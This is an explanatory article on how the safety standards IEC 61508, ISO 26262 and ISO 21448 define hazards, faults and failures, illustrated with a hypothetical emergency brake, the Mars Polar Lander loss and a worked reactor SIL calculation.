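# Hazards as malfunctions and shortfalls in IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

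## What do hazard, harm, fault and risk mean in safety standards?

A safety standard is an agreed procedure for finding out how a product could hurt someone and reducing that danger to a level people will accept. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue the best-known international ones. Three of their standards concern electronic systems whose behaviour can injure people. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronics that keep machinery, plants and vehicles safe. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. ISO 21448 covers vehicle functions that perform inadequately even though nothing in them has broken.

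These standards also matter to regulators. United Nations Regulation 157, on the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and German rules accept compliance with that standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). How a standard defines "hazard" therefore determines what a manufacturer has to look for in practice.

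ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of malfunction, but IEC 61508 does not. IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and the entry doesn't mention malfunction. In ISO 26262, a hazard is a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item", where the item is the vehicle system under analysis. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets this definition beside those of the neighbouring standards. Both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are about functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems functioning correctly, so both contain a great deal about preventing failures. This helps explain the common but mistaken belief that all such standards treat a hazard as something going wrong inside the system.

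### The common vocabulary

The shared starting point is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. It is a guide for the committees that draft safety standards, and its terms run through most of them:

- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm.
- A **hazardous event** is an event that can cause harm.
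- **Risk** is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

None of the four entries requires a defect, and neither does everyday usage. The IEC's official vocabulary lists "crushing hazard" and "drowning hazard" as examples in its entry for *hazard*, and a person can drown without anything malfunctioning.

An automatic emergency brake, for example, uses a camera and a computer to detect that a collision is close, then brakes without waiting for the driver. Sudden hard braking in traffic can hurt people, so in Guide 51's terms it is a hazard. A particular hard stop is a hazardous event. Whether it harms anyone depends on who is nearby and whether they can get out of the way. Guide 51 includes both factors in risk by defining the probability of harm as a function of exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility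 of avoiding or limiting the harm.

For example, suppose the system brakes hard once in 10,000 hours of driving, another car is following too closely one time in five, and half of those following drivers fail to stop. That makes one rear-end collision in 100,000 hours (1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/2). Combining this rate with an estimate of how badly such collisions injure people gives the risk. The calculation is the same whether or not the braking was justified.

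*Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter of reference definitions for system safety, gives an older and simpler definition of risk as the expected value of harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. The chapter traces this idea to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. Engineering definitions of risk, which are based on hazards and their likelihoods, are close to de Moivre's only if one assumes that the various probabilities are independent, and the author considers that assumption often unrealistic. The chapter also allows for harms that cannot sensibly be measured on one scale, so deaths, injuries and property damage may need separate figures that are not added together.

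Standards also differ over what counts as harm. IEC 61508 takes its wording from the 1999 edition of Guide 51 and includes damage to property and the environment. ISO 26262 covers only injury or damage to persons, a difference that Putze and colleagues note. A dented bumper is therefore harm under Guide 51 and IEC 61508 but not under ISO 26262.

Calling something a hazard does not mean that the product is bad. Guide 51 states that all products and systems include hazards and therefore leave some risk. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. It describes the belief that "safe" means protected from every hazard as a misunderstanding. If hard braking is listed as a hazard of an emergency brake, someone must estimate the risk and, if it is too high, reduce it, first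 by changing the design, then by adding guards, and only after that by warning the user.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 also covers ordinary use. Its procedure is to identify the likely users, the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then each hazard that arises at any stage from installation to disposal. These hazards include hot surfaces and sharp edges on products without faults, as well as broken parts.

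A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a broken part or a programming mistake, that can cause a failure. A failure is the event in which a system stops doing what it is supposed to do. Writers disagree on whether the written specification or the makers' intent determines what the system is supposed to do.

### The standards and their dates

Six standards or sets of rules work with some version of this vocabulary, each in its own field.

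| Standard | What it governs | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, across industries | Second, 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate specification or performance in vehicle functions that rely on sensing their surroundings | First, 2022 |
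| ISO 14971 | Risk management for medical devices | Third, 2019 |
| UL 4600 | The overall safety argument for autonomous vehicles | Third, 2023 |
| Aircraft rules | Safety assessment of civil aircraft and their systems, with the industry guides ARP4754 and ARP4761 | Both guides revised in 2023 |

Several industry-specific standards are based on IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* lists related standards for process plants, nuclear power stations and machinery, along with ISO 26262 for cars. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes the ISO 26262 series as the adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. However, the two standards define hazard differently.

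Committees are revising all three core standards, whose current editions date from 2010 (IEC 61508), 2018 (ISO 26262) and 2022 (ISO 21448). Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the register entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A draft of Part 8 of the next ISO 26262 went to ballot in October 2026. Its scope statement, in the register entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, still refers to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong. The second edition of ISO 21448 was still a working draft in July 2026.

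### One brake, four accidents

The emergency brake is a convenient test for all these definitions because both car standards cover it. It is an electronic system that can malfunction, and it is also one of the emergency intervention systems that ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) singles out, since its safety depends on perceiving the road correctly. Suppose it harms someone in four different ways.

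In **Case A**, a short circuit makes the car brake when the road ahead is clear. The driver behind has no reason to expect this and runs into the back of the car.

**Case B.** The engineers specified that the system should brake for cars and pedestrians, but they forgot cyclists. The system does not brake for a cyclist, and the car hits her.

**Case C.** The sun is low and shines straight into the camera. The system does not detect a man crossing the road, so it never brakes. Nothing is wrong with the camera, which performs as well as any other of its type would.

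**Case D.** A child runs into the road. The system detects the child in time and brakes hard, as it should, and the child is unhurt. The car behind is too close to stop, and its driver breaks a wrist in the collision.

People may mean at least three things when they say that the brake "worked" in some of these cases and not in others. They may mean that no part is faulty, meaning that every component and line of code is in the condition its designers called for. They may mean that the system meets its specification, the written account of what it must do. Or they may mean that it fulfils its makers' intent, which is what they wanted it to do, whether or not they wrote it down.

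| Case | No part is faulty | The specification is met | The makers' intent is fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short circuit | No | No | No |
| B: forgotten cyclists | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: low sun | Yes | No | No |
| D: correct braking, rear-end collision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries rest on assumptions. Case B breaks the makers' intent only if they wanted to protect cyclists and overlooked them when writing the specification. If they had decided to leave cyclists out, the brake would have worked as intended, and the cyclist would have been just as badly hurt. *Definitions and Terminology* classes this kind of oversight as a requirements-specification error, a mismatch between the conditions a system meets in use and the use its specification describes. It distinguishes these from design errors, where the design fails to fulfil the specification, and implementation errors,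 where the finished system fails to fulfil the design. The mistake in case B is in the specification that later work is checked against, so every later step may be flawless.

Case C depends on how the specification is worded. The table assumes that it requires the car to brake for pedestrians in daylight, with no exception for glare. The complete system then fails to meet its specification, even though the camera meets the narrower one on its own data sheet. If the specification had excluded low sun, the middle entry would be "yes" and the accident would look much more like case B. Conversely, a car with two sensors, one of which has failed, has a faulty part but may still meet its specification.

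In case D, design intent is better understood as the makers' intent that the system stop for a child than as a broader intent that nobody get hurt. The broader reading would make every injury a departure from design intent, so the term would no longer distinguish a brake that did its job from one that did not. The case also assumes that the makers considered the traffic behind, knew that a hard stop would sometimes cause a rear-end collision, and judged that the child should come first. If they had not considered the traffic, the specification would have a gap, and case D would be closer to case B. The driver with the broken wrist was therefore harmed even though the system works well in all three senses.

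Case D is clearly a hazard under Guide 51's definition, since hard braking in front of another car is a potential source of harm whatever the reason for it. But ISO 26262's definition appears to exclude it, because nothing malfunctioned.

The wide definition can make normal operation a hazard. *Definitions and Terminology* considers defining a hazard as any state of the system that, together with some plausible state of its surroundings, is enough to cause an accident. Taken literally, this would make an airliner's routine flight a hazard, because the aircraft might meet a storm. The paper concludes that such a definition needs heavy refinement to exclude states that inevitably follow from operating a system as intended. Such refinement could easily exclude case D as well, because an emergency brake is meant to brake hard.

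The chapter instead defines a hazard as something that substantially raises risk. This definition gives no single answer in case D, because braking raises the risk to the driver behind and sharply lowers the risk to the child. The hard stop probably lowers the combined risk. But the chapter also allows risk to be assessed for specific groups, and on that basis the system created a hazard for the driver behind by braking as intended.

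If case D is a hazard, an analyst must estimate how often the following car will hit the car in front and how severe those collisions will be, and must consider whether earlier, gentler braking could protect both the child and the driver behind. Otherwise, nothing in the hazard analysis calls for this work, though a manufacturer may still do it.

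## When does a system count as having failed?

A standard that ties hazards to malfunction needs an account of malfunction. The fullest one comes from dependability theory, the part of computer engineering concerned with when people can justifiably trust a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, is a common reference. By its definitions, the forgotten cyclist in case B is the victim of a failure, even though the brake met its specification.

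### Function, specification and service

In this scheme, a system's function is what people intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. The system's service is its behaviour as users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a service failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.

The function is therefore the measure of correctness, because the specification only describes it and may be wrong. A system can fail by breaking its specification, as the brake does in case A when it stops the car on a clear road, or by following a specification that describes the function badly, as in case B. Avizienis and colleagues call the mistake in the document a specification fault, which is close to what ISO 21448 later called an insufficiency of specification. The fault may be an omission, like the forgotten cyclists,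 or something wrongly included, such as an unwarranted assumption or a typing error.

Older definitions of failure compared the service with the specification alone, and some teaching material does the same. The University of Washington's *Critical Systems Engineering* slides, for example, define a fault-free system as one whose behaviour always conforms to its specification. They add that such a system may still fail because of specification errors, which makes sense only if "fail" means something more than violating the specification.

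The narrower definition is attractive because two engineers with the same document and the same record of events will usually reach the same verdict, and a supplier knows what it has promised. Its drawback is that, under this definition, case B contains no failure.

The 2004 taxonomy grew out of committee work that began in 1980, with earlier versions in 1985, 1992 and 1995. According to the 2004 paper, the 1995 version added an analysis of inadequate specifications. The 2004 paper explicitly defines failure with respect to the function rather than the specification's description of it, so the specification itself can be faulty, as can the wiring and the code.

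### From fault to failure

A failure is the last step in a causal chain that starts with a fault. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, and an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. In case A, the fault is the short circuit. Suppose it puts a false value into the brake computer, indicating an obstacle ten metres ahead. That value is the error. The failure occurs when the error affects the car's external behaviour and the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

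Faults can lie dormant. The omission in case B was present when the car left the factory, but it had no effect until a cyclist rode into the car's path. The computer's model of the road then contained nothing to brake for, so the car drove on.

Many errors never become failures. A second sensor may contradict the false reading, or the computer may overwrite it before anything uses it. The chain repeats at every scale because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, as when a camera's failure is a fault in the emergency brake.

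Only some of these chains start with a broken part. In their slides *Dependability and its Threats* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie and Randell attribute about 60% of failures in computer systems such as electronic switches and back-end servers to development faults and about 10% to internal physical faults, excluding malicious attacks. In larger controlled systems, such as commercial aircraft, human mistakes during operation are the leading cause of failure.

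### Who decides that a specification was inadequate?

A definition based on intent needs somebody to say what the intent was. Avizienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only afterwards, from its consequences. They do not say who should judge, and they mention boards of inquiry and courts only for deciding whether a harmful mistake came from professional incompetence. They treat it as a sign of a specification fault when a service complies with the specification but its users still find it unacceptable.

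This leaves some doubt about whose intent counts. An emergency brake designed to ignore cyclists works as its makers intended, but it probably fails by its buyers' expectations, since few people would expect such a brake to ignore cyclists. The taxonomy seems closer to the buyers' view. It includes deliberate faults without malice, which are bad decisions that usually come from trading safety or quality against performance, convenience or cost. According to the taxonomy, people often recognise these as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. The cyclist's expectations don't count on either reading, because she is not a user of the car.

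Hazard analysts work before the first car is sold, so a judgement of failure that can only be made after an accident is of little use to them. Avizienis and colleagues expect engineers to justify a specification's adequacy in advance, but their definition of failure does not include a method for doing so.

### Checking a specification in advance

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out what such a justification would have to contain. They separate what people want to be true in the world (the requirement) from what the machine must do at its boundary with the world (the specification). Between the two stand domain assumptions, which describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The three must fit together like this:

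D, S ⊢ R

The requirement R must follow logically from the domain assumptions D together with the specification S. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach this as the Zave–Jackson validation formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. Describing the framework's mature version, published in 1997, Zave writes that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

The small worked example in Jackson and Zave's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The computer cannot sense anyone entering. It can sense coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile close the gap: each entry needs its own push first, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Hence

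entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The turnstile's mechanics guarantee the first inequality. The software has to guarantee the second by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins.

Jackson and Zave stress that observation can prove a domain assumption false. For example, a tester could discover before the zoo opens that two visitors can get through on one push. In that case the first inequality is false, and the zoo will lose money even if the software follows its specification.

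The formula does not determine the requirement, which Jackson and Zave call the customer's prerogative, or how broad it should be. They ask whether the requirement in their example is about a turnstile, admitting visitors or the zoo's profits, and answer that engineers must fix the subject by writing down which events they mean. Their list defines entering as pushing the barrier to its final position. A boy who climbs over the top has not entered by this definition, so the requirement still holds even though he is in the zoo without paying.

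False domain assumptions have caused serious accidents. In September 1993 an aircraft landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds because the braking system had not detected that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. The textbook section *11.2 Reliability requirements*, published by O'Reilly, reports the inquiry's finding that the braking software had operated according to its specification. The specification was evidently based on the assumption that a landed aircraft would show the signs of landing that the software checked for, but this aircraft did not show them during those nine seconds.

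For case B, suppose the requirement is that the car never hits a road user whom timely braking would have saved. The specification tells the system to brake when a car or a pedestrian is in its path. The domain assumptions are that cars and pedestrians show up on the sensors in time and that hard braking stops the car. The requirement follows only if we also assume that every road user is either a car or a pedestrian, which ordinary observation shows to be false. The engineers can therefore find the specification inadequate without waiting for an accident, but only because the requirement covers road users in general. If the requirement had also been limited to cars and pedestrians, it would have followed from the specification and the domain assumptions, and the check would have missed the omission.

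In Case D, by contrast, if the only requirement is that the car must not hit the child, engineers can derive it from the specification and the assumptions without mentioning the traffic behind. To derive a second requirement, that a hard stop never injures anyone in a following car, they must also assume that following drivers always leave enough room. In the earlier calculation, that assumption was false for one driver in five.

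No specification can guarantee both requirements when a child is close in front and a car is close behind, because any stop quick enough to avoid hitting the child may injure the driver behind. The makers have to weaken one requirement, presumably the second. They might allow one rear-end collision in 100,000 hours of driving, a limit the earlier figures just meet. Both requirements then follow, so the specification is adequate even though a driver still breaks a wrist.

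Writing down the second requirement is what brings the driver behind into view. The formula does not prompt anyone to write it.

### Reliable parts and a lost spacecraft

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenges the link between failure and harm more directly. She argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability are different properties and that neither implies the other. Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that cause an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

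Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure. Operators who depart from a written procedure are unreliable, but they sometimes prevent an accident by doing so.

Leveson keeps to the older sense of failure, in which a component that satisfies its specified requirements has not failed, even if those requirements are bad for the larger system. She would therefore say that the brake in case B did not fail, while Avizienis and colleagues would say that it did, even if they all agreed on what happened on the road.

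Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on 3 December 1999. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reconstructed the probable sequence of events in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000). The lander unfolded its three legs at about 1,500 metres, while still on its parachute. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over.

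The jolt of unfolding made the sensors give a brief false signal, whose mean length ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds in tests. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and took two positive readings in a row as a landing. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more therefore always registered as a landing, while one shorter than 10 milliseconds never did.

The software could not shut down the engines until the radar showed 40 metres. At that height it checked for sensors stuck in the "on" position and found none, because the jolt had happened a minute earlier. But the earlier "landed" indication was still in memory, because no line of code cleared it. The software shut down the engines, and the lander fell the last 40 metres and hit the ground at 20 metres per second or slightly more.

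The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so other causes remain possible. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the board had compelling evidence for the early shutdown but no flight data to confirm it. JPL's case for an early shutdown rests mainly on tests, including two with a lander built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber that reproduced Martian temperatures. Either test would have ended in an early shutdown. An engineer working on that later lander discovered the flaw after pressing the touchdown button too soon, releasing it, and seeing the engines shut down anyway.

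In Leveson's view, nothing in the lander failed. The false signals from the legs were normal and expected, and the software handled them as its programmers had been told it should. The designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact. She calls this a component interaction accident, and thinks such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow too complex for anyone to foresee every interaction. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she examined five spacecraft losses and found that in most of them the components had worked as specified.

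### Was a requirement broken after all?

One can reply that the lander as a whole still violated a requirement. According to JPL's report, the system-level requirements prohibited the software from using the touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height the project later changed to 40 metres. Engineers omitted only that sentence when they copied the system requirements into the software specification, so the programmers wrote software that met its specification but violated the system requirements.

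The reply is largely right about this accident. The lander was supposed to land intact and did not, so under the 2004 taxonomy this is a service failure caused by a specification fault. The software also seems more at fault than Leveson's book suggests. The board refers to software errors and notes that the flight software had to protect against premature touchdown signals, a requirement Leveson repeats in her own spacecraft paper. The claim that "every component met its requirements" is true only if "requirements" means the software specification.

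The missing sentence is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. The software recorded a landing at 1,500 metres but gave no command until 40 metres, so a literal-minded programmer could say that it didn't "use" the data too early. The sentence was meant to guard against failed sensors and false signals but mentioned neither, and the board thinks a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have believed that the rule had already dealt with them. Nobody can say with confidence that the software broke the rule without knowing what the rule was for, so the system-level verdict depends on intent, as the verdict in case B does.

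Leveson also argues that a system can be unsafe even when the whole system, and not just each component, is reliable. A chemical plant can reliably make its product for years while releasing poison into the neighbourhood. The plant's mission is to make chemicals, and not harming the neighbours is a constraint on how it does so, so the plant can achieve its mission while violating that constraint.

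Engineers can write the constraint into the requirements, and then the leaking plant has failed too. This is sensible practice, but an unsafe plant then counts as failed only if someone anticipated the harm. Engineers have to start from the harm to identify the risk of poisoning the neighbours, because they would never find it by listing the ways the plant might stop making chemicals.

Constraints can also conflict. Leveson's example is an automatic train door, which must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform but must also open anywhere in an emergency. If the doors open in a tunnel to let passengers escape a fire, someone may be hurt on the track even though the doors worked as their designers intended.

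### Harm from correct service

If failure is measured against intent, case B counts as a failure. This measure still does not cover what happens to the driver behind in case D, because there is no fault, error or departure from correct service. ISO 26262 has the same limit because its definition of malfunctioning behaviour also refers to "design intent".

Writers who consider causes of harm other than failure often consider only bad requirements. Rushby's *Critical System Properties* (1993) opens by warning that correct operation can also have serious consequences if engineers have built the system to flawed requirements. In case D, the wrist breaks even if the requirements are the best available.

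The 2004 taxonomy nearly covers this case. It defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment, without mentioning failure, and the environment includes the driver behind. A broken wrist is hardly catastrophic, but a rear-end collision can kill. However, Avizienis and colleagues grade the harm only of failures, by comparing it with the benefit of correct service. The harm from a minor failure is about equal to that benefit, and the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude greater. The scale counts correct service only as a benefit, so it omits the injury to the driver behind when braking saves the child.

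## Where does IEC 61508 place the hazard?

IEC 61508 places the hazard in the machine that people need protection from, and engineers look for it before they design the protection. A reactor can burst, or a train can hit a car on a level crossing, without any electronic part having failed. Engineers then add electronics to make such events rarer or less harmful.

### The equipment under control

IEC 61508 calls the dangerous thing the equipment under control (EUC), which covers equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant used for manufacturing, transport, medicine or other activities. An EUC control system makes the equipment run as its operators want. In *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, the safety consultant Fowler (2022) reads "equipment" broadly enough to include the traffic on a road or the aircraft passing through a block of airspace. Fowler describes the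 EUC as "inherently hazardous", whatever its form.

Fowler's example is a busy road that pedestrians need to cross. The EUC is the flow of traffic, and the control system is the drivers, who obey the signals and try not to hit anyone. The main hazard is that moving traffic and pedestrians need the same piece of road at the same time, which happens even when nobody makes a mistake and nothing breaks. Fowler adds two hazards that involve a lapse. A driver may fail to avoid a stray pedestrian, and a pedestrian may not notice an oncoming car.

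Clause 7.4.2.3 in Part 1 of the standard requires engineers to find the hazards of the EUC and its control system under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including fault conditions, foreseeable misuse and malevolent action. Because these circumstances are not limited to faults, hazards that arise while the machine runs normally count too.

IEC 61508 deals with malfunction because its subject, named in its title, is "functional safety", the part of safety that depends on protective systems functioning correctly. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, illustrates the boundary with a level crossing. Functional safety covers whether the barriers come down for a train, but not whether their paint contains lead. The standard therefore requires a broad search for hazards and then regulates one kind of remedy, electronic protection, which can fail.

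The standard's scope used to put more emphasis on failures. In IEC's 1997 text of Part 1, it covered possible hazards "caused by failures of the safety functions". Anyone who read only that line could reasonably conclude that the whole standard was about malfunctions. By IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition, the line referred instead to achieving a tolerable risk by means of safety-related systems.

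### From risk to safety integrity level

The calculation starts with the EUC risk, which is the risk of a particular hazardous event before anyone adds protection. Engineers compare it with the risk that society will tolerate, and the difference is the necessary risk reduction. A safety function has to achieve this reduction by bringing the equipment to a safe state or keeping it there. The electronic system that carries out the function is a safety-related system. A footbridge over Fowler's busy road would also reduce the risk, but the standard does not cover how to design such measures.

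Suppose a chemical reactor would burst 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, if only its ordinary controls kept the pressure down. People will tolerate 0.00005 bursts a year, or one in 20,000 years. Assume that every burst is equally severe, so that the rates can stand in for the risks. The safety function is a pressure sensor, a computer and a valve that cuts off the feed. If the valve prevents the burst whenever the function works, the function may fail with a probability of at most

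0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005

That is one failure in 2,000 demands. The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and 0.0005 falls in SIL 3.

| SIL | Probability of a dangerous failure when the function is needed (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
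| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL belongs to a safety function, not a product. When a supplier sells a "SIL 3 controller", the label means that the controller can support safety functions up to SIL 3, not that the reactor is safe or even that anyone has worked out what the reactor needs.

The figure of 0.1 bursts a year also depends on how well the ordinary controls work. The standard limits how reliable a manufacturer can claim they are. To claim that a control function fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, the manufacturer must treat the control system as safety-related and build it to the standard.

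In some industries nobody can estimate the EUC risk. Ladkin's example is air traffic control, where the unprotected risk would be the rate of collisions if aircraft had flight plans but no controllers. No statistics exist, because controllers have been at work for as long as there has been a significant risk of collision. Fowler points to clause 7.5.2.4 as a way round the problem, because it lets engineers set a tolerable rate for the hazardous event directly. For example, if one such event in 100 kills somebody, and people will tolerate one death in 10,000 years, the event may happen once in 100 years. Engineers still need a good estimate of how often the event leads to a death.

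### A function that works but does too little

Now suppose the reactor's valve closes every time but is too slow for the fastest reactions, so it prevents only 99% of bursts. The remaining 1% is 0.001 bursts a year, 20 times the tolerable rate.

A higher SIL hardly changes this. The reactor bursts about 0.00105 times a year if the function fails once in 2,000 demands, and about 0.001005 times a year if it fails once in 20,000, which is SIL 4. Even a function that never failed would leave 0.001 bursts a year. To get below that rate, the plant needs a faster valve or a gentler reaction.

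Fowler expresses the general point as an equation:

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

The term on the left is the risk reduction people actually get. δR(max) is the reduction the safety function would achieve if it never failed. Fowler subtracts two terms from δR(max). δR(c) is the new risk from corrupt operation, such as a valve that closes at the wrong moment, and δR(l) is the protection lost when the function doesn't operate at all.

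The reactor needs a reduction of 0.1 − 0.00005 = 0.09995 bursts a year. The slow valve's δR(max) is 0.099, which is too small before anyone has considered a single failure. Suppose the engineers fit a faster valve that prevents 99.98% of bursts when it works, so δR(max) rises to 0.09998. If corrupt operation causes 0.00001 bursts a year, failures to operate may add no more than 0.00002:

0.09998 − 0.00001 − 0.00002 = 0.09995

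The function may now fail on at most one demand in 5,000, instead of one in 2,000. The new target is still SIL 3, but the original was too lenient because it was set on the assumption that a working valve prevents every burst.

Fowler takes the standard's "target failure measure", the figure that engineers look up in the SIL table, to include ineffective and corrupt operation as well as total loss. On that reading, the slow valve "fails" once in 100 demands and misses its target. This is a sensible way to count failures, but it can mislead a designer into buying more reliable parts for a valve whose only problem is its speed.

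Fowler concludes that engineers must first ask what a safety function achieves when it works, and only then how often it may fail. In the road example, a signal-controlled crossing has to hold the traffic long enough for the slowest pedestrians to cross. If it doesn't, an old man may still be in the road when the cars start moving. Engineers would miss this hazard if they studied only lamp and timer failures, because it can occur when every lamp and timer is working.

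Fowler complains that much safety practice consists of just such studies. In a 2015 paper, Fowler judged some safety standards in rail and air traffic management "wholly inadequate" because they concentrated on reliability and neglected what the systems achieve. The equation holds regardless of that judgement, which rests on one consultant's reading of those industries' documents. The 2022 paper leaves the comparison with current practice to its readers.

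Fowler finds the same mistake in arguments for self-driving cars. In April 2021 the UK's Transport Secretary, Grant Shapps, promoted them by pointing out that 85% of road accidents involve human error. Fowler attributes about 1,450 of the 1,752 road deaths in the year to June 2019 to such accidents. But human drivers also prevent many accidents, which the statistics don't record. A computer that never made typical human mistakes could still cause more deaths if it was worse than human drivers at preventing other accidents.

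### The four braking accidents

In this model, the emergency brake is a safety function, the EUC is the moving car, and the driver is part of its control system. Case A, where a short circuit stops the car on a clear road, is corrupt operation. The forgotten cyclists in case B and the low sun in case C both reduce δR(max), as the slow valve did, because the brake does nothing for some of the people it ought to protect.

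Case D, in which the brake saves the child but the driver behind breaks a wrist, is harder to place. Fowler sets out the routes to harm in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. One branch covers a hazard that the safety function does not mitigate, either because it failed or because it was ineffective. The other covers corrupt operation. Neither covers a safety function that works as intended but injures somebody else. Engineers could deduct that injury from δR(max), but the much larger benefit to the child would obscure the deduction.

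The standard's procedure suits case D better than the diagram does. Clause 7.4.2.1, as Ladkin quotes it, requires a further hazard analysis whenever later decisions may change the basis of earlier ones. Adding automatic braking is such a decision, because the car can then stop hard in traffic without the driver's involvement. The standard also allows engineers to build safety functions into the EUC control system, and clause 7.4.2.3 covers that system in normal operation as well as in fault conditions. An analyst who follows both clauses should therefore list the hard stop as a hazard. But this is an inference from general wording, and a hurried analyst could miss it because neither clause specifically mentions the side effects of protection.

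### Ladkin's objections to the definitions

After listing the hard stop, analysts still have to decide whether the child's safety justifies the risk to the driver behind. Ladkin argues that IEC 61508 is little help with such trade-offs. The standard sets a tolerable level of risk for each hazardous event separately, whereas a calculation of expected harm would add the risks together.

Ladkin's example is a jet fuel that engineers tested in the 1980s because it would burn less fiercely after a crash. It would also have needed new pumps and pipes, which might have made engine failures in flight more likely. Suppose that fires after crashes kill two people a year, engine failures kill one, and the tolerable limit for engine failures is four deaths a year. A new fuel that prevents all the fires but raises deaths from engine failure to four would meet every separate limit, yet total deaths would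 rise from three to four. Ladkin also notes that a trade-off can be missed entirely if one of the risks, such as a fire in the wiring, falls outside functional safety.

Other objections concern the wording. The standard defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" but explains neither "potential" nor "source". On "potential", Ladkin recalls W. V. O. Quine's question about how many possible fat men are standing in an empty doorway, which has no clear answer. In Ladkin's most charitable reading, a hazard is a state or event that already contains most of the causes of an accident, so that one or two more would bring it about. This reading doesn't require a failure, so a car braking hard with another close behind it would be a hazard even if both cars were working properly.

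The definition of risk as a combination of the probability of harm and "the severity of that harm" is ambiguous when several harms are possible. Ladkin is certain to get a scratch from cycling sooner or later, and might be killed. Cycling looks as harmless as using a screwdriver if the certainty of harm is combined with the severity of a scratch, but as dangerous as jumping off a tall building if it is combined with the severity of death. De Moivre's sum over all outcomes avoids this ambiguity.

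IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk by what society accepts. When Ladkin wrote, more than 5,000 people were dying on German roads every year, and Germans kept driving. Ladkin argues that, by the standard's definition, roads in Germany and everywhere else were therefore safe. This conclusion seems hasty, since people may put up with a risk that they also want the police to reduce. But the standard doesn't specify whose acceptance counts or how to determine what they accept.

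Ladkin was criticising the first edition, and the second edition, published in 2010, addresses some of the criticism. The first edition counted damage to property as harm only if it led to people being hurt. An Airbus A340 ran off the runway at Quito in 2007 and had to be scrapped, but nobody was injured, so under that definition no hazardous event had occurred. The second edition counts damage to property as harm even if nobody is hurt. Ladkin also objected that an airbag does not return a wrecked car to a "safe state", and so did not seem to qualify as a safety function. A note in the second edition covers systems that only make the consequences less severe, but the definition of a safety function still refers to a safe state.

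The objections to SILs have lasted better. A function that may fail once in 10,000 hours has no SIL, even though people's lives may depend on it, because the table of SILs stops at one failure in 100,000 hours. Ladkin cites work from 1993 which found that testing cannot practically demonstrate software failure rates below about 10⁻⁵ an hour. Every SIL for continuous use requires a rate lower than that.

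### Mistakes in the specification

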